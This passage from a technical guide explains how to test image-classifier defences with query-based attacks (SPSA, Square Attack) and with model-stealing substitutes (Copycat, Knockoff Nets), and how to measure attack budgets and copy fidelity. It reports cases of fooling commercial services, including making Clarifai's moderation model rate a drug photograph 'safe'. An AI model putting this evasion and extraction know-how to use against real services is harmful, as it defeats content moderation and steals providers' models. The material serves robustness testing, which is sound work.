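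torchattacks has no stopping rule beyond the number of steps, and it returns the last image it reached. If an earlier step had already fooled the model and a later one undid the damage, the run counts as a failure. Checking the image after every step costs one extra query each time, which is negligible beside the 256 or more that the step itself takes.

### How much an undefended model needs

The comparison of SPSA with coordinate-wise ZOO in the previous section was part of a larger test, in which Uesato and colleagues varied the batch size and also ran natural evolution strategies (NES). The target was an undefended ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 75% ordinary accuracy, and each attack had up to 300 steps at ε = 2. These are the accuracies that remained:

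| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

At a batch size of 256, SPSA could use up to 153,600 evaluations on each image, and the undefended model still classified 29% of the images correctly. If a defended ImageNet model kept 29% accuracy under the same settings, that would not be evidence that the defence had any effect. An ε of 2 is a tight bound, and the attack would need fewer queries with a looser one.

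CIFAR-10 images are much easier to attack. On an undefended network with 94.5% accuracy on unmodified images, SPSA brought accuracy below 5% after 2,048 evaluations, and all three attacks reduced it to 0% within 32,768. If an SPSA run at ε = 8 leaves an undefended CIFAR-10 model at 40% accuracy after several thousand evaluations, it very likely has a wrong setting.

Uesato and colleagues found that large batches take longer to produce their first successes but eventually succeed on more images. They chose a batch size of 8,192 for reliability and suggest smaller batches when queries are limited. Someone testing a defence usually wants the reliable setting, even if a real attacker could not make that many queries.

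### What SPSA revealed about defences

The budget mattered because Uesato and colleagues wanted to retest published defences. One defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression involves rounding, so the whole system has no usable gradient. The original evaluation had relied on examples made against the undefended network. Against such examples, the JPEG system kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 2. SPSA reduced accuracy to 0% by querying the whole system, including the compression step.

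The other defence that SPSA defeated was PixelDefend, whose accuracy dropped from 75% to 10%. The 10% figure comes from only 100 images, because PixelDefend runs its own optimisation for every query and SPSA needs a great many queries. With so few images, the true accuracy under this attack could plausibly be anywhere between about 6% and 17%. The researchers also concede that a run with more computation might have found further adversarial examples. The drop is far too large for either uncertainty to change the conclusion that SPSA defeated PixelDefend.

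An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, both at ε = 8. Only 0.2% of the images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD.

The same paper reports that gradient attacks broke other defences, including the denoiser from the first section, though some later summaries wrongly credit SPSA with breaking them all. A defence that randomly resized and padded images fell from 36% to 1% when the researchers followed gradients averaged over the randomness. A detector that flagged 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples caught none when PGD optimised the images to evade it as well as fool the classifier.

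### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues describe these failures with a quantity they call obscurity. Let L be the model's true adversarial risk, meaning its average loss when each image has undergone the worst change that ε permits. Let L̂ be the average loss that a particular attack f manages to cause. Then

obscurity to f = L − L̂

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, L is the error rate under a perfect attack and L̂ is the error rate under the attack used in the test. L̂ can't exceed L, since no attack can do more damage than the worst permitted change. Robust accuracy is 1 − L, so the measured accuracy, 1 − L̂, is always an upper bound on it.

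The earlier attack, which transferred single-step FGSM examples from the undefended network, gave PixelDefend an error rate of 25%. SPSA raised it to 90%. For the images tested, the true risk is therefore at least 90%, and the obscurity to the earlier attack is at least 65 percentage points. Nobody can compute the obscurity to SPSA itself, because that would require knowing L.

A tester can ask whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if they existed. For the JPEG defence, the answer was no even before anyone ran a query, because the original attack had never been adapted to the compression step. The same question applies to an SPSA run with one step or a zero gradient.

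### The attack on Clarifai

Bhagoji, He and colleagues showed that estimated gradients also work on a commercial service in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, the 2018 version of their paper. Their attack on Clarifai's detector for "not safe for work" images succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), with about 200 queries and one minute per image. Clarifai's content-moderation model, a separate product, rated a photograph of a white drug and a syringe as "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, at ε = 16, it rated the altered photograph as "safe" with a confidence of 0.67.

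The researchers divided the pixel values at random into groups, moved one group at a time up and then down, and gave every value in the group the same estimated slope. This method is not SPSA, which moves all the pixel values in every query.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested SPSA on their own models, with a single direction per step and around 4,000 steps. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with 7,680 queries per image, SPSA succeeded on 88.0% of images and the grouped method on 99.0%. On MNIST, SPSA succeeded on 96.7% and the grouped method on 98.4%. They found SPSA much more sensitive to the probe size and the step size than their own method.

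Their results suggest that the step size limited SPSA on CIFAR-10. The average Euclidean distance between the original and attacked images was 44.4, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value in an image by 8, the most the bound allowed, would produce a distance of 443. If SPSA had changed all the images on which it failed (12% of the total) by that much, they alone would have brought the average to about 50. So at least some of them stopped well inside the bound, where larger steps or more of them might still have worked.

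### Square Attack and its successors

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues thought the choice of gradient-free optimiser was relatively unimportant. That may be true for undefended models and unlimited queries, but the methods differ a great deal at a realistic query budget.

Square Attack (2020) replaced SPSA in most evaluations. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes it as picking a square at a random place in the image, changing the values inside by +ε or −ε, and sending the result to the model. The attack keeps the square if the score moves in the right direction and otherwise tries another. It never estimates a gradient. Every query tests a complete candidate image, most of it already at the edge of the bound, whereas SPSA at its full setting makes 16,384 queries before taking its first step. Using squares also helps because convolutional networks are especially vulnerable to changes of that shape.

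*Back in Black* (2021) summarises early results in which Square Attack failed less often and needed fewer queries than other score-based attacks, and did about as well as PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that Square Attack is now part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for measuring robustness.

The recent comparison closest to SPSA uses NES, which performed almost identically to SPSA in the tests above. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports that NES failed on 14.9% to 29.6% of ImageNet images, depending on the test, while Square Attack failed on at most 0.3%. This version of NES adjusted the positions and sizes of 50 squares instead of individual pixels, so the result is only indirect evidence about SPSA. If anything, searching over squares probably helped NES.

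In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), Square Attack succeeded on all 100 selected images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It took an average of 471 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 2,209 on ImageNet. The paper's own method made smaller and less visible changes, but it did not succeed on every ImageNet image.

Square Attack is no longer the most query-efficient choice either. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 29 query attacks and ranked MCG first among those that use scores. MCG and the other attacks with the lowest query counts use a surrogate, a local model used to find promising changes, so they combine SPSA's query-based search with Copycat's use of a local model. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that powerful score-based attacks can now succeed with only dozens of queries. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing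 Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, still consider the optimiser's effect on score-based attacks under-explored.

*DIGN* (2026), which proposes a defence based on random noise, is one example of current practice. It allowed Square Attack 5,000 score queries per image and averaged 20 random predictions for each query, a total of 100,000 predictions per image. The defended CIFAR-10 model kept 75.7% accuracy under this attack. To score each finished image, the evaluation averaged 16 new predictions so that a single chance result could not decide the outcome.

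The averaging matters because Square Attack keeps or rejects each square by comparing scores, and against a noisy model it may keep a useless square because noise made one score look good. SPSA tolerates such errors better, as its estimate already averages over many pairs. It may also suit targeted attacks, for which *RobustBlack* warns that random search can be inefficient. For a defence that returns scores, it is sensible in 2026 to run Square Attack as the main score-based test and SPSA as a second one, because Square Attack is stronger and needs fewer queries.

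### Checks for an underpowered run

The most basic check is to run the same attack on the same network without its defence, with everything else unchanged, including the images, ε, the query budget and the form of the answers. Accuracy should fall close to zero. Bhagoji and colleagues found that rounding the probabilities of undefended models to two decimals reduced the success rate of their attacks to 28.0% at most. If the real service rounds its probabilities and the tester's undefended copy does not, the tester may attribute the effect of rounding to the defence. Zheng and colleagues found that large modern networks such as ConvNeXt-T resist query attacks better than ResNet-50 does, so a budget that works on a small old network may be too low for a new one.

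A related check is to run the attack on the defended model without a bound. If ε covers the whole range of pixel values, the attacker can replace the image with anything, so accuracy has to reach 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes gradient attacks that failed this check. One of them, the iterative method MIM, left a ResNet-20 at 16% accuracy with no effective limit on the change. The paper attributes this to gradient masking with the loss function it used. For this check, SPSA needs enough steps, each large enough, to cross the whole range. A hundred steps of 0.01 would only just do so, even if Adam never shortened any of them.

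A defended model can need a much larger SPSA budget than an undefended one, so success on the undefended model doesn't show that the budget is large enough. Dong and colleagues ran 100 steps of SPSA at ε = 8/255 on two CIFAR-10 models. The first row is for a model with ordinary training, and the second is for an adversarially trained one.

| Model | Batch 256 | Batch 512 | Batch 1,024 | Batch 2,048 |
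|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 60.7% | 58.1% | 55.8% | 54.4% |

The smallest batch is enough to pass the check on the undefended model, but each doubling of the batch size still lowers the defended model's accuracy by 1.5 to 2.6 points. PGD with 20 steps lowered that model's accuracy to 50.0%. Dong and colleagues measured 48.3% when they counted an image as robust only if it survived every gradient attack they tried, so SPSA overstated the model's robustness by 6 to 12 points.

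The tester should keep doubling the number of directions, and separately the number of steps, until accuracy stops falling. Using the same images each time makes small changes easier to see. If the budget runs out while accuracy is still falling, the report should show the accuracy at every setting tried, not only the last.

If the tester has the model's parameters, they can also compare SPSA with PGD. PGD uses the exact gradient, so SPSA should do slightly worse, as it did against adversarial training in both Uesato's and Dong's experiments. If SPSA does much better, something is masking the gradient and the PGD result is worthless. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* reports masked gradients in classifiers built from random features and traces them to occasional very large random frequencies, which leave PGD with uninformative gradients.

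If SPSA does far worse than PGD, its budget is probably too small. The kernel study used only 16 samples per step. One of its models, a Gaussian support vector machine, kept 50% accuracy on small images of clothing under SPSA at ε = 20/255, but only 8% under PGD. An SPSA run that weak can still reveal masking if it beats PGD, as it did on the random-feature classifiers, but its failure to beat PGD on the other models is much weaker evidence that they are free of masking.

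PGD can also overestimate a model's robustness. Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with a method called feature scattering. It kept 70.9% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps, but 37.5% under an attack on the network's internal features. Even if SPSA had given an accuracy within a point of PGD's, both figures would have been more than 30 points too high.

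## Building a Copycat substitute and measuring how good the copy is

Copycat has fewer settings than SPSA, but it too can fail without an error message. Its first stage always produces a trained network, even when that network hardly imitates the target model. Attacking a poor copy reveals little about the defence, so a tester has to measure how closely the copy matches the target before relying on it.

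### From unlabelled images to a trained copy

Correia-Silva and colleagues build the substitute in five steps.

1. Gather a large and varied pool of images. They don't have to show anything the target model is meant to recognise.
2. Throw away any labels that came with the images.
3. Send every image to the target model and store the stolen label it returns.
4. Take a network that somebody has already trained on another task, and replace its last layer with one that has an output for each of the target's classes. The new layer starts with random weights, while the other layers keep theirs.
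5. Fine-tune this network on the pool, which means continuing its training with the stolen labels as the right answers.

Step 5 minimises the average of ℓ(g(x), f(x)) over the pool. Here f(x) is the stolen label for image x, g(x) is the substitute's list of probabilities, and ℓ is a loss that grows as the substitute gives the stolen label less probability. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so if the target model labels a photograph of a bus "surprised", the substitute learns to do the same. In the 2018 experiments, the substitutes needed at most five passes through the data.

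### Why pictures of other things are informative

A classifier trained to recognize seven facial expressions assigns every image to one of those seven classes, even a photo of a bus. The classes therefore divide the space of all possible images into decision regions, and each label the classifier returns shows the attacker which region the image falls in.

Suppose a target model reduces each image to two numbers, u and v, and answers "happy" if u is larger than v and "sad" otherwise. For photographs of faces, both numbers lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who has no photographs of faces sends other pictures, for which u and v range from −5 to 5. The same rule produces these answers, so a substitute that fits them will learn nearly the same boundary between "happy" and "sad" and will match the target's answers on most faces.

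The example is easy because its boundary is a straight line, so distant points help locate it. A deep network's boundaries curve, so its answers for distant images are less useful for locating the boundary between one person's face and another's. The attacker therefore needs a great many images, and some of them must be a little like the images the network was built for, at least in the features it uses.

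In a longer 2021 study, also titled *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva and colleagues looked for such images. Their target model represents each image as 4,096 numbers just before its output, and they reduced these to a point on a two-dimensional map. The task images formed a cluster for each class. The unrelated images were more spread out, but they surrounded the clusters of the classes the model had assigned them to.

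The map makes the overlap look somewhat better than it is. The researchers selected the unrelated images for closeness, plotting three neighbours with the same label for every task image. They also rescaled the two sets separately, which removes any overall shift between them.

Stronger evidence comes from a failed experiment in which the researchers sent the target models three million images of random pixels instead. The models labeled these so unevenly that some classes had too few examples to train on. Natural photographs spread much more evenly across the classes, probably because they contain the edges, curves and textures that a network's features respond to.

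### How accurate the copies were

The 2018 experiments involved classifying faces by expression (seven classes), objects by kind (nine classes), and satellite images by whether they showed a pedestrian crossing. The researchers trained a target model for each task and did not use its training images to train the copies. The table gives accuracy on separate test images, averaged so that every class counts equally.

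| Network | Expressions | Objects | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| In-domain images, correct labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| In-domain images, stolen labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Unrelated images, stolen labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Unrelated, then in-domain images, stolen labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

The network with correct labels represents what an honest competitor could build by collecting a smaller set of relevant images and having people label them. It came last on every task. The network with stolen labels was trained on the same images and scored 0.9, 7.9 and 2.1 points higher. Correia-Silva and colleagues conclude that reproducing the target's predictions, including its mistakes, may matter more than having correct labels.

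The large gain on objects is probably also due to a difference between datasets. The target model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the test images came from the same dataset, whereas the in-domain images came from STL-10. Stolen labels pass on some information about CIFAR-10 from the target model, which correct labels for STL-10 images cannot do.

In-domain images helped most with expressions, where they raised the score of the copy trained on unrelated images from 83.0% to 87.4%. The in-domain set had 65,660 images, including altered versions made to enlarge it.

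The "unrelated" images in the rest of the pool included many of the objects the object copy was learning to name, since ImageNet has plenty of cats, dogs, ships and lorries. The expression copy and its target both started from networks that could already recognise faces. Pretraining is easy to overlook in such comparisons. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only 18 stated whether the substitute started from pretrained weights.

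Unrelated images don't always work. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an attempt to use everyday photographs and medical images of another kind to copy a medical image classifier. The copies reached at most about 40% accuracy, which is better than guessing but far below the results in the table.

### Copying a commercial service

Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied the Microsoft Azure Emotion API, a paid service that recognised facial expressions. Labelling 3,420,662 unrelated images cost $342.07 and took 95 hours. The copy was 34.1% accurate on the test faces, and the API was 35.1% accurate.

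A second copy was trained only on the 65,660 pictures of faces. Their labels cost $6.57 and took under two hours to collect, and this copy reached 35.4%. An attacker who can find relevant images may therefore get an equally accurate copy for a fiftieth of the price.

The API's own accuracy was poor. Random guessing among seven expressions would give about 14%, and the target model the researchers trained themselves got 88.7% on the same faces. A weak model's accuracy is easier to match, so the copy is less impressive than the small gap suggests.

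By the 2021 study, Microsoft charged $1.00 per thousand images for the first million, ten times the 2018 price. A copy needed a million unrelated images to reach 90.3% of the API's accuracy, so the attack cost at least $1,000. With 1.5 million images the copy reached 96.2%, and doubling the pool to three million added only 0.2 points.

### More classes, other architectures and smaller pools

The 2021 study extended the method to seven tasks and dropped some assumptions that had favoured the attacker. Many networks subtract the average training image from each input. The 2018 copies used the target's average image, which a real attacker would not have, but the 2021 copies were made without it.

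The researchers also balanced the classes. A target model may give a large share of unrelated photographs the same label, and a substitute trained on those labels would learn to overuse that class. They duplicated randomly chosen images from the rare classes and dropped images from the common ones. In 2018 they had tried discarding images until the class balance matched that of the target's training data, but this removed over 40% of the pool and didn't help.

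The next table shows each copy's accuracy as a share of the target's. All the copies learned from unrelated images, about 3.1 million before balancing. The targets and one set of copies used the VGG-16 design. The other set used AlexNet, an older design with less capacity.

| Task | Classes | Target's accuracy | VGG-16 copy | AlexNet copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 101 | 69.2% | 96.7% | 78.0% |
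| Traffic signs | 30 | 97.9% | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 10 | 92.4% | 99.0% | 91.6% |
| Objects | 9 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 91.0% |
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 98.1% | 83.7% |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.8% |

With 101 classes, the copy was slightly worse and needed more data. Its accuracy levelled off after about a million images, compared with around 100,000 for most of the others. The researchers' cost estimates are a little more cautious, allowing 100,000 images for three of the tasks and 500,000 for the other four, including human actions, to reach 90% of the target's accuracy. Both figures are far below the 3.4 million images in the original experiment, so a tester with a limited budget can start with a smaller pool and see whether more images still improve the copy.

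The AlexNet results show how much a wrong guess about the architecture can reduce a copy's performance, but part of the loss comes from AlexNet itself. When the researchers trained it on the target's own data with correct labels, it classified only 58.0% of the human actions correctly. On every task, the AlexNet copies reached at least 92.9% of the performance of AlexNets trained that way. A tester who doesn't know the target's design should therefore choose a substitute with plenty of capacity.

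The researchers trained the expression target three times from different random starts and copied each version. The copies reached 96.7% of the targets' accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so small differences between single runs mean little.

### Copying with scores

Copycat uses only the hard label, although many services also return a probability for each class. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, trained their substitutes on the full list of probabilities. Each query then yields more information than a hard label does, because the probabilities show how close the target model came to choosing each of the other classes.

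Each target received 60,000 photographs drawn at random from either the ImageNet or the OpenImages collection. On four tasks, the copies reached between 81% and 96% of the target's accuracy. One target distinguished 200 species of bird, over 90% of which never appeared in the ImageNet photographs. The copy still identified 68.0% of the test birds, compared with 76.5% for the target.

Orekondy and colleagues then reduced the output of a target that recognised 256 kinds of object. When the target returned only the winning class, the copy kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had reached with full scores. It kept 91% with the top two probabilities and 96% with the top five. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimals lowered the copy's accuracy by about 1%. The same rounding severely weakened the gradient estimates of Bhagoji and colleagues, so a service that rounds its scores may resist a direct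 attack and still be easy to copy.

Another method learns during the attack which kinds of image are worth sending. When the pool included the target's own training images, the copy of the bird classifier needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000. The gains were small when the pool held only outside photographs.

Their attack on a real face-analysis service cost $30 and produced copies with 76% to 82% of its accuracy. The service returned nothing for pictures without a face, so they had to send faces. Correia-Silva and colleagues avoided this problem in their Azure experiment by using the cheaper version of that API, in which customers marked where the face was, and marking the whole of every image.

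### Copying with fewer queries

Most experiments in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues used fewer than 50,000 queries. The exceptions were mainly attacks that generate their own images instead of using real ones, and these often needed millions of queries.

Modern image generators have made synthetic images much more useful for training a copy. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports that a copy trained on images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, reached 81.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 hard-label queries. DisGuide, an earlier method, reached 12.57% with the same number of queries.

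*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) combines generated images with a way of saving queries. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, and an image generator turns them into pictures, so each picture has a probable label before any query. If the substitute confidently predicts the same label, the attacker accepts it without a query. The attacker queries the classifier only on pictures for which the substitute predicts a different label or has low confidence.

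The targets were large pretrained networks, each adapted to a new task with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. After 10,000 queries, copies made with this selection method reached 83% to 97% of the target's accuracy on five tasks when they started from the same pretrained network as the target, and 49% to 76% when they started from a different one. The abstract reports the top figure, 96.60%, alongside the claim that the attack works "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but that figure comes from a test in which the copy and the target started from the same network.

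The older Knockoff Nets method reached 77% to 93% in the first situation and 8% to 49% in the second. Much of the success in these tests therefore comes from knowing which public model the target was built on. A tester who gives the attacker that knowledge should report it, because it can affect the results more than the choice of extraction method.

Other researchers try to recover the target's actual parameters. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) does this from hard labels alone, and its copies agree with the targets on more than 98% of labels. The targets are tiny, though, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) explains why larger networks are difficult. Some units are active for almost every input, and to recover their parameters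 the attacker has to find inputs that switch them off. Finding such inputs becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

People copy models to gain their abilities as well as to evade them. Training one model on another's answers is also called distillation, and in 2026 a dispute arose over companies that do this with the answers of American language models. These companies want the original's capabilities, so a copy that does the same work well is a success even if it makes different mistakes. An attacker who wants to evade a classifier needs a copy that also makes similar mistakes.

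### Why similar accuracy does not mean a faithful copy

Suppose two models each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. The first gets images 1 to 10 wrong and the second gets images 11 to 20 wrong. They have the same accuracy, but they agree on only 80 images.

More generally, if the target's accuracy is a and the copy's is b, their agreement lies between

a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|

with a minimum of zero if the first expression is negative. The lower limit applies when the models never make a mistake on the same image. The upper limit follows because the more accurate model must be right on some images that the other gets wrong, and the two disagree on all of those.

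Correia-Silva and colleagues judge a copy by dividing its accuracy by the target's. They write that a perfect copy would have the same accuracy as the target because it would "hit and miss the same images". That is true, but a copy could also match the target's accuracy while missing different images. This table gives the agreement between copy and target, averaged over classes as the accuracies are, that would be consistent with their 2018 results for unrelated images.

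| Target | Copy's share of target's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 93.7% | 71.7% | 94.3% |
| Objects | 98.6% | 89.3% | 98.7% |
| Crossings | 99.2% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| Azure Emotion API | 97.3% | 0% | 99.0% |

For the Azure API, the ratio gives almost no information about how often the copy and the API agreed. Both were wrong on about two thirds of the faces, so they could have reached these accuracies without giving the same answer for any face. That is very unlikely, since the copy learned from the API's answers, but measuring how closely they matched would require comparing their answers directly.

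The 2021 study offers some evidence that its copies resemble their targets. The researchers drew heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction, and the maps for copy and target usually highlighted the same parts of the image, such as the eyes and mouth for facial expressions. The maps differed most for human actions. However, the researchers compared the maps by eye on chosen images, and two networks can rely on the same pixels but predict different expressions.

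Wang and colleagues call the same accuracy ratio the "attack success rate", which a reader could easily mistake for agreement or for the success of adversarial examples.

### Measuring agreement on held-out images

Agreement is simple to measure. The tester sends the target model images on which the substitute did not train, and counts how often the two give the same class:

agreement = (number of images with f(x) = g(x)) / (number of images)

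Here g(x) stands for the substitute's top class. The images should come from the service's real task, because the attacker wants to cause mistakes there. They don't need correct labels. If the true agreement is 90%, the measured agreement will usually be within two percentage points of that with 1,000 images, but could easily be six points off with 100.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting the copy's accuracy alongside the target's, as well as the agreement between the two models, which they call fidelity. They also advise counting any queries used to label a validation set, since an attacker who chooses the best of several substitutes by comparing them with the target needs those queries too.

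A high agreement rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. If two models with 90% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 81% or 82% of images, and separately trained networks tend to agree more often than that because some images are hard for all of them. A tester can train a comparison network on correct labels until it is about as accurate as the copy, then measure its agreement with the target. If the copy agrees with the target on 91% of images and the comparison network on 90%, the copy has learned little about this particular target from the stolen labels.

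Agreement on the target's mistakes is more revealing than overall agreement. If the target model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 labelled test images, the tester can count how many of those 50 the copy assigns to the same wrong class. A network that has only learned the task is unlikely to repeat the target's errors, except on images that would mislead any model.

### Agreement near the decision boundaries

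Most test images lie well inside a decision region, where even a rough copy gives the right answer. An adversarial example has to cross a boundary, so the attacker needs the copy's boundaries to be close to the target's.

In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) measured this with targeted transfer. They altered each test image until the copy assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, then counted how often the target model chose the same class. For the two models to match, the copy must have learned roughly where a boundary is and which class lies on the other side. Moshruba and Parsa also measured agreement on random pixels, far from any real image.

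The table compares three copies of ordinary networks, each made with 102,400 hard-label queries. Both extraction methods start from 100 real images and alter them to create more queries. The single-step method moves each image once in the direction that raises the substitute's loss. The targeted method takes several steps towards other classes chosen at random.

| Copy | Agreement on test images | Agreement on random pixels | Targeted transfer |
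|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, single-step queries | 96.1% | 60.0% | 11.4% |
| MNIST digits, targeted queries | 98.4% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, single-step queries | 24.4% | 65.4% | 2.3% |

On the digits, two copies whose agreement on test images differed by only 2.3 points differed by a factor of more than four in targeted transfer. Once agreement on ordinary images is above about 95%, it is therefore a poor guide to how well a copy will work for an attack. The method that did better chose its queries to cross the boundaries, while Copycat uses random photographs.

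The CIFAR-10 copy was almost useless on real images but matched the target on 65.4% of random-pixel images. This is probably because the target assigns most random-pixel images to a few classes, as the targets in the 2021 Copycat study did, so a copy can match it by learning to predict those classes. Agreement on random-pixel images is worth reporting only alongside agreement on real images.

There is no standard test for targeted transfer. In the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, 12 papers reported some kind of transfer score, and the largest change they allowed to a pixel (ε) ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger changes transfer more easily, and Moshruba and Parsa allowed 64/255, eight times the usual bound for CIFAR-10. A tester should use the same ε as in the main test.

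The tester can also compare the two models' boundaries without making adversarial examples. The tester picks two held-out images, one that both models classify as "cat" and one that both classify as "dog", and gradually blends the first into the second. Binary search finds a point where the target's label changes from "cat", and a second search finds such a point for the copy. With 8-bit images, eight queries to the target locate its boundary to within one grey level. If the two boundaries are typically 2 grey levels apart, the copy is accurate enough for an attack with ε = 8, but if they are 40 apart, an image that has only just crossed the copy's boundary may be far from the target's. This test covers only the directions between pairs of images, so it complements targeted transfer but doesn't replace it.

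### When the target gives different answers to the same image

A service that adds noise or switches models may give different answers to the same image, so even a perfect copy can't always agree with it. Suppose a moving target defence chooses at random between two models that disagree on 10% of images. On those images, a copy that always gives the same answer to a given image matches the service at most half the time. Its highest possible overall agreement is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

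Moshruba and Parsa call this ceiling "output consistency". They estimate it by sending each image 25 times and taking the average share of answers that match the most common one. Dividing the measured agreement by the ceiling shows how much of the reproducible behaviour the copy has captured.

They needed the correction because they were studying spiking neural networks, which process an image as a series of random pulses. Without it, their spiking digit classifier looked much harder to copy than an ordinary network, because its copy agreed with it on random pixels only 37.8% of the time, compared with the 60.0% in the table. But the spiking network's ceiling on those images was 63.6%, and its copy reached 59.5% of that, so the two copies were about equally good.

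Random answers also put errors into the stolen labels. Moshruba and Parsa countered this by sending each image five times and keeping the most common answer, so the same number of queries covered a fifth as many different images. Agreement on test images stayed at 90%, but targeted transfer rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as for the ordinary network. A tester should therefore try repeated queries before concluding that a service that randomises its answers can't be copied well enough to attack.

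## Attacking the substitute and carrying the result to the service

An attacker with a trained substitute can compute the substitute's exact gradient, use it to make each adversarial example, and send the rounded image to the service. The attacker needs queries only to label the pool and submit these images. A tester also has to send every original image to check that the target model classifies it correctly. For 1,000 test images, that makes 2,000 queries, in addition to those used to label the pool and measure agreement on held-out images.

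Much of the research on transfer skips the extraction. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who sends the target no queries while making the examples and uses another model to which they have full access. Such studies show which attacks transfer better, but a Copycat substitute may do better or worse than the models used in those studies.

### The attack on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

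In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) gave the first practical demonstration of this attack on a remotely hosted neural network, using only the labels it returned. They had no large pool of images, so they generated one from a small seed set.

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target model for their labels and train a substitute on them.
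3. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel value by a fixed amount λ, up or down according to the substitute's gradient.
4. Ask the target for the labels of the new images, add them to the set and train the substitute again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The formula for step 3 is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x))

where c is the class the target gave to x, and F_c is the substitute's probability for that class. As printed, this moves the image deeper into class c. Moshruba and Parsa go the opposite way in their version of the method, towards the boundary. Papernot and colleagues themselves did better when they reversed the direction every few rounds. After nine rounds, the substitute agreed with a local target on 89.3% of test images instead of 78.0%. They suggest that the reversal helps because the images otherwise run out of the permitted range, but it also sends some queries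 towards the boundary.

The set doubles each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. To save queries, the researchers later added only 400 new images per round from the fourth round on, which brought the total down to 2,000. The table shows how often each target misclassified FGSM examples made on the substitute.

| Target | Substitute | Queries | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
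| MetaMind | Neural network, 150 seeds from MNIST | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Neural network, 100 seeds drawn by hand | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, query-saving version | 2,000 | 95.83% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | Logistic regression, query-saving version | 2,000 | 97.72% |

The paper gives only one query count for MetaMind, 6,400, which fits the hand-drawn seeds. It does not fit the headline rate of 84.24%, because doubling that attack's 150 seeds six times gives 9,600.

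The targets were easier to attack than one might expect of commercial classifiers. Papernot and colleagues had trained all three themselves by uploading MNIST digits to the companies' automated training services. The attack could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. The misclassification rates also include digits that the targets got wrong before any attack (5% for MetaMind and about 8% for the other two).

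The MetaMind substitutes were poor digit classifiers, with accuracies of 81% and 67%. The researchers were trying to match the target's boundaries near real images with few queries, so the low accuracy mattered little. In a test on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71%. Copycat, by contrast, aims for accuracy on the task. Oliynyk and colleagues' review of model copying excludes work that deals only with transfer, because that work has a different purpose and is evaluated differently. A tester can combine the two approaches by first training a Copycat substitute, then using a few thousand queries on altered versions of real task images.

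### When an example transfers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the conditions from a linear approximation. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an image and ĝ the gradient of the substitute's. If the bound is on Euclidean distance, the best move on the substitute has length ε and points along ĝ. It raises the target's loss by about

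ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

The cosine measures how well the two gradients align, just as it measured the quality of an SPSA estimate. The length ‖g‖ depends only on the target, and a target with small gradients is harder to attack from any substitute.

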